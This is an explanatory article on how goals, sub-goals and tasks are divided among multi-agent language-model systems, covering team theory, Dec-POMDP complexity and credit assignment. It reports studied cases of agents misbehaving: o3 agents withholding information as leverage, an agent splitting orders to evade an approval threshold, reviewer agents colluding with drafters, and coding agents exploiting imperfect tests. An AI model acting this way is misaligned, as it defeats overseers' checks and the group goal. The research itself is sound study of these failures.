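# Shared Goals, Sub-goals and Task Allocation in Multi-Agent AI

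## What it means to divide goals and tasks among AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. The builder of such a system has to decide what goal each agent works towards, and whether agents get their tasks from a plan made in advance, from a supervising agent, or by choosing for themselves. These two decisions are easy to confuse because giving an agent a task usually also gives it a goal.

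### Language-model agents, alone and in groups

Most agents of this kind run on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. Software around it, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes what happened and begins again. An agent repairing a faulty program might edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try a different edit. A program that puts every document through the same series of model calls has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

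Many agents can run on the same model at the same time. Each agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, so two agents that have read different files have different information.

That limit is a main reason for running several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question among subagents, each of which searches the web in its own context window and returns a condensed answer. A group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, both 2025 models, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. On one question, which asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and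 failed.

The group also used far more tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic reports that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

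Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give further reasons why one person or company might deploy several agents. Parts of a task may have to be done separately and at the same time, the whole task may be too complex for one agent, or the owner may want other agents that can complete the task if one fails.

Groups of agents can now be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ordinary companies are well behind this. Reid and colleagues interviewed firms in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations have plenty of agents but rarely connect them on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. Different employees' agents may still interact by accident in a shared calendar or document, without anyone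 having decided how their goals fit together.

### Objective structure

The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation behind that 2026 report, had earlier published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), on agents that a single organisation controls. The earlier report uses the term *objective structure* for "how goals and tasks are distributed across agents". This includes whether all agents work towards the same objective or the designer has divided the work into separate but related sub-goals with independent objectives. It also includes whether the designer assigns tasks beforehand, a supervising agent allocates them as work proceeds, or the agents select tasks themselves.

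Here, a goal is a standard of success, and a task is a piece of work. An agent can hold the whole goal while doing one small task, as a bricklayer can want the house finished. The phrase "sub-goals with independent objectives" covers two different situations. A sub-goal is part of a larger goal, and achieving it normally helps the whole. An independent objective is an agent's own measure of success, which can rise while the group's result falls. There are therefore three goal structures (a shared goal, sub-goals and independent objectives), and each can be combined with any of the three ways of allocating tasks.

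| | Designer assigns tasks in advance | Supervisor assigns tasks during the work | Agents choose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | One agent drafts replies to customers and another checks them | A triage agent sends each security alert to a suitable investigator | Sixteen agents write a compiler, each claiming an open problem |
| Sub-goals | Separate agents forecast demand, buy materials, schedule the factory and arrange shipping | A lead agent splits a research question among subagents | Agents take parts of a large codebase from a queue and convert them to a new framework |
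| Independent objectives | One agent keeps products in stock and another keeps down the cash that stock ties up | An orchestrator passes requests to agents that answer to different departments | Agents fishing in one lake each decide how much to catch |

Some of these examples are working systems. The research system is Anthropic's. The compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, comes from an experiment Carlini ran at Anthropic with no supervising agent, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. ServiceNow, a business software company, sells an orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across departments. The lake is one scenario in GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models exhaust a shared resource. The supply chain and the quarrel over stock are invented illustrations from a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues.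 The email, security and codebase examples come from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for engineers.

The guide also shows how easily a system can move from one cell to another. In its general account of agent teams, workers claim tasks from a shared queue. In its codebase conversion example, a coordinator assigns each part to a worker. Only the allocation changes, while the agents, code and goal stay the same. Goals can change just as easily while the allocation stays the same. ServiceNow's orchestrator belongs in the bottom row if each department judges its agent by its own figures, and one row higher if the company judges only whether the employee's request went through. The email pair belongs in the top row as long as both agents know the whole aim and are accountable for the reply that is sent. If the drafting agent knows only "write a reply", it has a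 sub-goal.

Real projects also combine ways of allocating tasks. Carlini let most agents pick the problem that looked most obvious to them, but gave a few standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

### Four reference settings

In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe four typical settings to help organisations recognise their own systems. The simplest is a single agent that carries out a whole task, such as a travel assistant that plans and books a trip. This setting is not in the grid because there is nothing to divide, but its faults carry over to every larger system.

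In the setting called a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates, one agent holds the main task, breaks it up, assigns the parts as it goes and assembles the results. The delegates generally cannot see the full task. This setting is in the middle cell of the grid, as is Anthropic's research system.

A collaborative swarm has no central control. Its agents share a high-level goal, communicate often, and decide together how to split the goal and recombine the pieces. Reid and colleagues suggest it for open-ended work, such as tracing the cause of an infrastructure failure. It belongs at the top right, with the compiler. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding product, is a commercial version in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

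The last setting, the distributed autonomous task force, consists of long-running agents that each have a distinct, lasting job, such as human resources, finance or IT support. They start without knowing all the other agents that exist and have to discover them. Their goals fit their own domains and may not match the organisation's. That puts them at the bottom left.

The three group settings therefore lie on a diagonal. The goal structure, the allocation method and the pattern of communication all change from the swarm to the orchestrator to the task force. Reid and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and it works well for recognising common designs, but it is less useful for finding causes. For example, in their table of how exposed each setting is to each kind of failure, they rate the task force worst for clashing motives. Its separate goals are the likely cause, but comparing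 the settings alone cannot rule out its fixed tasks or its sparse communication. Identifying the cause requires comparing systems within one row or one column.

### Three things that "objective" can mean

An agent built on a language model has objectives in at least three senses, and these objectives can conflict.

One is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in agents to rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking whether code runs correctly. A company that builds a team of agents from a purchased model usually had no influence over this reward, but the reward still affects how the agents behave. According to the 2026 report, models trained to converse with a single user have trouble keeping several counterparties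 apart, and models trained to be agreeable tend to defer to a consensus among their peers.

Another is the instruction in the prompt, which tells the agent what to do this time. In a group, another agent may write it instead of a human. Anthropic's lead agent writes the prompts for its subagents, and Anthropic found that each prompt needs a stated objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

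The designer also has a measure for judging the result. For its research system, Anthropic had a separate language model grade each output for factual accuracy, accurate citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools, giving a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. The grade applies to the finished answer, so a subagent can follow its prompt exactly and still contribute to an answer that fails.

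Carlini's compiler project shows how the second and third senses can differ. The prompt told the agents to keep going until the work was perfect, but they could check it only against a set of tests. Carlini put most of his own effort into those tests, and he warns that the verifier must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, and he had to add stricter automatic checks. The tests measured correctness well but hardly measured efficiency. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it produced slower code than GCC, a standard compiler, does with all its optimisations switched off.

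Agents can share an objective in one sense but not in another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical objectives from merely symmetric ones. Two agents that win or lose a prize as a team have identical objectives, while two that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric ones. Giving every agent the same instruction therefore doesn't ensure that their objectives are identical. If five departmental agents are told to "Maximise your department's score", each has a different objective because each
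 is responsible for a different department.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Coordination risk is the chance that agents produce a bad joint result even though each works acceptably. An error by one agent is a different problem, even when it spreads. In the supply-chain illustration from the 2025 report, for example, the forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units as 105 thousand, and the other agents make the mistake expensive by ordering materials, booking overtime and hiring trucks to match.

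Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same objective, or very nearly. Because they agree on the best result, the distance by which they fall short of it measures how badly they have miscoordinated. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, acting as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Both drivers had the same goal of clearing the road, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it, so the experiment shows that a common goal is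 not enough. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, however, so the 77.5% failure rate does not indicate how often real agents bring incompatible habits to a job.

*Conflict* covers agents whose objectives differ but are not completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. Examples include warfare, an overfished lake, and the conflict in the bottom left of the grid, which Reid and colleagues describe. The cash-flow agent requires executive approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This loses the bulk discounts and reduces profits, although each agent meets its own target.

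Agents with sub-goals can fail through miscoordination or conflict. When each sub-goal serves the shared goal, the failures are miscoordination, where two agents do the same job or neither does it. When an agent can score well on its own sub-goal at the expense of the rest, the group has a conflict, even if the designer didn't intend one.

*Collusion* is cooperation that the designer or the public does not want. Markets are the standard case, because customers depend on sellers competing. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017; margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion among language-model agents in simulated markets, draws on their classification. Collusion also matters inside a single company, wherever one agent checks another. If the agent that reviews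 customer emails learned to approve poor drafts because this raised both its own score and the drafting agent's, the two would be colluding. A reviewer that was merely lax because it had no clear criteria would approve the same drafts, and the customer would receive the same bad reply. Anthropic reports that this is the most common way for teams to get this design wrong.

The rows of the grid largely determine whether a failure counts as miscoordination or conflict. The columns, which show how tasks are allocated, have no bearing on that classification but do affect how likely a failure is, because the allocation method determines which agent knows what the others are doing and how soon anyone can reassign a task that went to the wrong agent.

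## When all agents share one goal

One way to keep agents from working against each other is to give them all the same goal. Economists studied such groups, or teams, decades before language models existed. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose the team as a first step towards a theory of organisations because he considered it a particularly simple kind. Even with a shared goal, working out what each member should do can be very hard.

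### The team problem

In a 1972 book quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011), Marschak and his fellow economist Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Radner (2018) adds in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* that the members control different decisions and may base them on different information.

The world is in some state *x*, and agent *i* observes only *yᵢ*, which depends on *x*. The agent follows a rule *dᵢ* that gives an action *aᵢ* = *dᵢ*(*yᵢ*) for each possible observation. The team receives one payoff, *u*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*, *x*). The team problem is to find the rules *d*₁, …, *dₙ* that maximize the expected payoff.

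Suppose one agent maintains a database and another maintains the program that uses it. On any night, each has a new version ready with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and each knows only about its own. Switching both to the new version earns the team 1 point, switching neither earns 0, and switching only one breaks the service and loses 2 points. If each agent switches whenever its own version is ready, both switch with probability 0.64 and exactly one switches with probability 0.32, so the expected score is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. Never switching gives the same score, and without communication no other pair of rules does better. If each agent could tell the other whether it was ready, the expected score would rise to 0.64, even though their shared goal would be the same.

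The shared payoff removes conflicts of interest. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) describes the members' job as choosing rules for observing, communicating and deciding that maximise the payoff. No member can gain by lying to another, so the team needs no rewards for honesty. If the company had judged both the stock-keeping agent and the cash-flow agent on total profit, the stock-keeping agent would have had no reason to split its orders into purchases of $9,999.

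According to Radner, team theory covers both how to allocate decisions and information among the members and how to find good decision rules once that allocation is set. Even the second problem is hard. Radner solved one convenient case early on, in which the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic. Each agent's best rule is then a linear function of what it observes. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

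### Teams that act over time

In the team problem each agent acts once, but agents built on language models act repeatedly. Researchers model this repeated choice with a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that an agent sees only some of the state, and "decentralised" means that several agents each act on their own view.

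*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP as a list of nine items, ⟨*I*, *S*, {*Aᵢ*}, *T*, *R*, {*Oᵢ*}, *O*, *H*, *γ*⟩. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a team of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | The set of agents | Three agents |
| *S* | The possible states of the world, with probabilities for the first one | Every condition the code could be in |
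| *Aᵢ* | The actions open to agent *i* | Edit a file, run a test, wait |
| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | The probability that the agents' joint action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′ | The chance that a set of edits repairs a fault |
| *R*(*s*, *a*) | The reward, one number for the whole team | The number of tests that newly pass |
| *Oᵢ* | The observations agent *i* may receive | Files it has opened, error messages it has read |
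| *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) | The probability that the agents observe *o* after joint action *a* leads to *s*′ | The chance that a test run reveals a fault |
| *H* | The horizon, or number of steps | Fifty steps before the budget runs out |
| *γ* | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which sets how much later rewards count | 1, if a late repair is worth as much as an early one |

Each agent has a local policy, which maps the history of its own actions and observations to its next action. A solution is a joint policy, with one local policy for each agent, and the best solution has the highest expected total reward.

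Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy under decentralized control is NEXP-complete even for two agents. This places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 when *n* is 2, 65,536 when *n* is 4 and over 18 quintillion when *n* is 6.

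The proof uses a game about tiling a square floor. The game picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. Fixed rules limit which tiles may lie side by side. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, or if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so to avoid ever losing a point, both must follow the same complete floor plan, worked out in advance. For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the plan has to cover more than a million squares, but the game lasts only about 40 steps because the agents receive the coordinates one binary digit at a time.

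Amato's formula for the number of joint policies shows that two agents with two actions and two observations each have 64 over two steps, 16,384 over three and more than a billion over four. A single controller that received both agents' observations would have about 4.4 trillion policies over three steps, yet its problem is easier, so the number of policies alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The controller can find the best joint action for each history separately, working back from the last step. An agent with only its own observations can't do this, because its best action depends on what its teammate will do, which depends on what only the teammate has seen.

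No general procedure can efficiently turn a shared goal into the best possible instructions for each agent. The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so good teams are still possible. Amato notes that most real problems are too hard to solve optimally anyway. People who build teams of language-model agents generally write and test prompts without trying to calculate the best instructions, so they have no guarantee that the agents' behaviour is close to optimal.

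Some special cases are much easier. If every agent can see the whole state, a designer can solve the problem as if for one agent and have each agent carry out its part. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers cases between this one and the general problem. It reports that adding goal states, which give the team a definite target, does not by itself make the problem easier. Separating the agents' work helps more, since the difficulty drops to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe.

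### Choosing between equally good plans

Even when every agent knows everything relevant, several plans may be tied for best. Suppose three agents must complete three tasks, and each agent can do any one of them. Six assignments would get all three tasks done, all with the same payoff, so the goal gives no agent a reason to prefer one task to another.

If *n* agents each pick one of *n* tasks at random, they can choose in *nⁿ* ways, of which *n*! (that is, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) cover every task. The chance that they cover every task is therefore *n*!/*nⁿ*, which is 22% for three agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. On average, though, three agents still cover 70% of the tasks and ten cover 65%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone can pick up the remaining tasks later.

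Identical agents that choose independently and at the same time are most likely to cover every task if each picks evenly at random. If each agent picks task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *n* agents cover all *n* tasks is *n*! × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Copies of one language model are likely to pick one task more often than the others. If each of three copies picks the most obvious task 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the chance of covering all three is 4.8%, compared with 22% for even picking. Copies that use no randomness and receive identical prompts always pick the same task.

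When several ways of dividing the tasks serve the goal equally well, agents need something other than the goal to choose between them. They can use a convention set in advance, such as agent 1 taking task 1 and agent 2 taking task 2. This requires no messages, but each agent must know its own number and all must follow the same convention. Hammond and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 drivers on different countries' rules. Each driver had a convention, but the conventions differed, and the drivers blocked an emergency vehicle.

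A priority rule settles a clash after it happens. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated game to study cooperation. When several agents try to enter the same empty square, the agent with the lowest number gets it and the others stay where they are. With such a rule, a clash over the three tasks delays the team but doesn't leave tasks permanently undone. If the agents that lose a clash pick again at random from the tasks still free, the team covers all three after 1.83 rounds on average. Identical agents that don't pick at random need three rounds, because only one gets a task each time.

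Agents can also send each other messages, but if three agents simultaneously announce "I'll take the first task", they still conflict. Either one must announce first, or a shared record must accept only one claim per task. Differences in role or information can remove the tie by making one assignment better than the others. For example, it is better to give a task to an agent that has already read the relevant file, provided the other agents know it has done so.

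### Whether agents pursue the goal they are given

Team theory assumes that members want the team to succeed. Designers of language-model teams usually just write the goal in a prompt. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether that is enough to make agents cooperate, using a game where agents lose nothing by cooperating and the best strategy is obvious.

Ten copies of one model play employees of an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. A completed task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, so sending information neither helps nor harms the sender. Every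 agent's prompt includes the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and an instruction to cooperate. The agents should therefore ask for whatever they lack, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed an average of 204 tasks.

A group may fall short because its agents won't share information or because they can't manage the work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, software made all the requests, so the agents only had to send information and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

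| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

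OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its agents almost matched the program when software answered for them, but completed only 15% as many tasks when they had to answer for themselves. Their private notes fit this explanation. One agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the rules include no market. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers acknowledge that such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, by contrast, shared readily but were poor at asking.

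The separation is less clear for other models. When o3-mini's agents did everything themselves, they answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of their notes contained phrases of this kind. But their output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain this drop, and the agents may have struggled with the number of automatic requests. When software made the requests, even o3's agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they held every piece, compared with 100% when software answered requests, so withholding can't explain the whole shortfall.

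Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. Spelling out the best strategy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks, but it also gave each agent its own reward in addition to the common goal. The third remedy hid several things from the agents, including their own earlier notes and a board that listed each colleague's revenue. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. The board may have encouraged some models to compete, but the experiment changed too much at once to establish that.

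The title's claim about capability has weaker support than the findings about particular models. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability, as measured by users' ratings, and its output in the game (*r* = 0.16). With only eight models, the true correlation could still be substantial in either direction. All eight date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The experiment does show that a clear instruction to pursue a group goal was not enough to make several widely used models cooperate, even when helping had no downside for them.

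### Recognising that a task needs several agents

Agents that are willing to cooperate may still not know how. Yang and colleagues studied this in two simulated worlds. In the first, agents gather materials and make tools. A single agent can collect wood, but coal requires two agents with wooden pickaxes and iron requires three with stone pickaxes. These agents must all stand within one step of the material and collect it at the same time. In the second world, agents push blocks towards a goal, and a block of weight three moves only if three agents push the same side together.

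Yang and colleagues examined some of the messages in teams with a leader. When the tasks were easy, the leader gave each worker a different job. In a harder setting, the agents recognised that a task required cooperation but couldn't figure out how to do it. This finding comes from a few annotated conversations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The measurements contain a similar pattern. In three-agent teams of GPT-5.4-mini with a leader, attempts to collect materials fell short of the tool requirements by 57% on average. Leaders sometimes assigned materials that the workers had no tools to collect, and the workers tried anyway.

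The larger GPT-5.4 planned its tools much better, with a shortfall of 11% in the same arrangement, but it had more trouble getting enough agents into position, with an average shortfall of 36% against 12% for the smaller model. This probably reflects attempts at harder tasks more than worse coordination, since the smaller models spent much of their time on wood, which one agent can collect alone.

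More communication didn't reliably help. Three GPT-5.4 agents that couldn't exchange messages scored 809 on average, against 267 with a leader and 182 when they spoke in turn before acting. Each run had a time limit, so agents that talked had less time to act. The silent teams completed about 100 steps, while those that spoke in turn completed 54. But six GPT-5.4-mini agents scored 142 with a leader and 87 without communication. Yang and colleagues report that doubling the silent GPT-5.4 team to six lowered its score by 15%, which they attribute to agents competing for the same materials. The scores varied so much over the five runs, with standard deviations of 406 and 304, that this drop could easily be chance.

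One remedy is software that checks the agents' plans before they act. It groups agents that intend to work on the same task and estimates whether they will have the right tools, be in the right places and act at the same time. If it predicts a failure, it tells those agents which requirement they are likely to miss and lets them talk and replan. In one run with GPT-5.4-mini, the first warning led the team to stop gathering wood and start making tools, and the team then collected stone and coal. The agents already shared a goal and could communicate, and the software added specific information about what their joint plan lacked.

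A shared goal removes conflicts of interest only if the agents adopt it, and they must still work out who does what, who knows what and when to act. Training is one way to make agents adopt a common goal, but rewarding the whole team makes it hard to tell which agent earned the reward (*credit assignment*) and may let some agents contribute little (*free-riding*).

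## Rewarding the team or the individual in training

A developer who trains several copies of a model as a group must decide how to score each agent. Giving every agent the team's score keeps their objectives identical, but the only training signal is then one number for everything the agents did.

### What a team score leaves out

In a common training method, the group attempts the same task several times and the developer compares the attempts. If an attempt earns reward *R*, and all the attempts have mean reward *m* and standard deviation *s*, the *advantage* of that attempt is

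*A* = (*R* − *m*) / *s*

With a team reward, every word that any agent wrote during the attempt gets this same advantage. The model becomes more likely to write such words again in a similar situation if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If two agents find the right documents but a third copies a wrong figure into the answer, the answer fails and training discourages the good searching along with the bad copying. If the two searchers succeed while the third agent writes nothing useful, training encourages the third agent's unhelpful behavior as well.

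These errors average out over many attempts, because good searching occurs more often in teams that succeed. But larger teams need more attempts. If *n* agents make independent and equally variable contributions to the score, each accounts for 1/*n* of the variance. With nine agents that is 11%, so the developer needs roughly nine times as many attempts to measure the effect of one agent's behaviour as precisely as if it had worked alone.

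### Free-riding

An agent may also contribute little because contributing costs it more than it gets back. The economist Bengt Holmström described this problem in human teams, and Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies it to AI agents. Let *Y* be the team's output, *eᵢ* the effort of agent *i*, *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*) the cost of that effort to the agent, and *αᵢ* the agent's share of the output. More effort is worthwhile for the team when

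∂*Y*/∂*eᵢ* > *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*)

but the agent loses by making it when

*αᵢ* × ∂*Y*/∂*eᵢ* < *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*)

Suppose five agents split their output equally, and one of them can do a check that adds 10 to the output but subtracts 3 from that agent's own reward. The team gains 7 overall, but the checker receives only 2 of the extra output and ends up 1 worse off.

Malenfant tested language models on this choice in a game. An agent could answer a question of its own and keep the reward, or pay to find out which option was unsafe in another agent's case. In one version, a script played the other agent, and Malenfant varied the price *k* of the information and the agent's share *α* of the value of team success. Buying the information earned the agent more than answering its own question only if *α* was greater than 0.35 + *k*. Across nine prices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices within 0.013 of that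 threshold on average. It never bought the information just below the threshold and always bought it just above.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 bought the information in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by doing so. But in the full game, where models played both sides, it bought the information only 5.6% of the time at a price of 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any price. The models were responding to payoffs described in a prompt, so these results don't show what training on such payoffs would produce.

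A developer can remove the conflict by giving each agent the whole team reward instead of a share, which makes *α* equal to 1. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, did this and also charged the cost of effort to the team. Their reward was

*R* = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × the fraction of the team's token allowance used)

where *S* is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The agents were copies of a small model, with no leader and no fixed roles, and could message one another whenever they liked.

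In one task, each of four agents held a private number and the team had to list all four in order. Teams trained on a team reward solved 93% of new problems. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for submitting a correct list itself, teams solved 13%. Sharing its number helped only an agent's teammates, so under individual rewards the agents learned to read the messages they received before sending any, and many eventually sent nothing.

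In another task, agents searched a maze that any of them could solve alone, and team and individual rewards produced no significant difference. Reports from teammates helped each agent find the exit, but no agent started with private information that the others needed. Jha and colleagues used models of only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained each version once, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the gap in the number task is large, and it shows that a team reward can prevent free-riding as well as permit it. A team reward removes the reason to withhold help, but it gives the developer only a noisy measure of who helped.

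### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A developer can keep the team's goal and still give each agent its own score by working out how much worse the team would have done without that agent. If *G* is the team's score, the *difference reward* of agent *i* is

*Dᵢ* = *G*(all) − *G*(all but *i*)

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes a broader average. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value *φᵢ* is the average amount by which the score rises when agent *i* joins:

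*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *G*(*S* and *i*) − *G*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of agents that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* joined before *i*. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make this division fair: agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that never affects the score gets none, and the credits add up to the team's score.

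The difference reward and the Shapley value can differ for the same agent. For example, sites A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each site counts once however many agents stand there. Agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 is at B, so the team earns 16. If agent 1 left, agent 2 would still cover A and the team would still earn 16, so agent 1's difference reward is 0, and so is agent 2's. Agent 3's is 6, because the team would lose the points for B without it. Agent 1's Shapley value is 5, because it adds 10 points in the half of the possible joining orders where it comes before agent 2, and nothing in the other half.

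Site C is empty, and the team would earn 20 if agent 2 moved there.

| | Difference reward now | Difference reward after the move | Shapley value now | Shapley value after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (at A) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 2 (moves from A to C) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 3 (at B) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the rewards | 6 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

The move raises agent 2's difference reward from 0 to 4, the same amount by which it raises the team's score. Any change in agent *i*'s behaviour changes *Dᵢ* and *G* equally, because *G*(all but *i*) doesn't depend on what agent *i* does. The Shapley value lacks this property. It gives agent 2 credit for site A in the orders where agent 2 arrives first, even though the team would have covered A anyway. As a result, agent 2 loses a point by doing what is best for the team.

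Shapley values can even lead a team away from its best arrangement. With one agent at each site, the agent at C has a share of 4, which it could raise to 5 by joining the agent at A. The team's total would then fall from 20 to 16, and no agent could improve its own share by moving again. Yang and colleagues propose Shapley values as a training signal for language-model teams, partly because they expect an agent that duplicates another's work to earn almost nothing. That is true of difference rewards, but under Shapley values the two agents that duplicate each other in this example earn 5 each. The proposal is theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave the experiments to others.

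Difference rewards correctly measure the effect of one agent's move, but the agents still need a convention or a message to decide which of them moves. Agents 1 and 2 would each gain by moving to C if the other stayed, but if both move, the team covers only B and C and earns 10. Difference rewards also don't add up to the team's score (at the start they total 6, not 16), so they would be a poor way to split a fee among contributors.

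Difference rewards and Shapley values both require extra computation. For nine agents, difference rewards require the team's actual score and nine more scores, each with a different agent missing. Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible group, and nine agents form 512 groups, counting the empty one.

An individual reward that misses part of an agent's contribution can work worse than a plain team reward. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained small neural networks to play Overcooked, a cooking game. In the layout they tested, a counter separates two chefs, and the only one who can reach the ingredients has to pass them to the other to cook. When both chefs shared the bonuses for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot, their final policies scored 65.6 on average. When the same bonuses went only to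 the chef who performed the step, the average was 0.4. The supplier got nothing for its part in the cooking and stopped passing ingredients. The total bonus for each step was the same in both versions, so the drop came from the change in who received it.

### From estimated credit to replayed conversations

Earlier research on multi-agent learning usually estimated each agent's credit, because rerunning a game without an agent was slow or impossible. COMA, a method from 2018, uses a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the value of the agents' joint action. An agent's advantage is the predicted value of what the agents did minus the average prediction over the actions that agent might have taken instead, with its teammates' actions unchanged.

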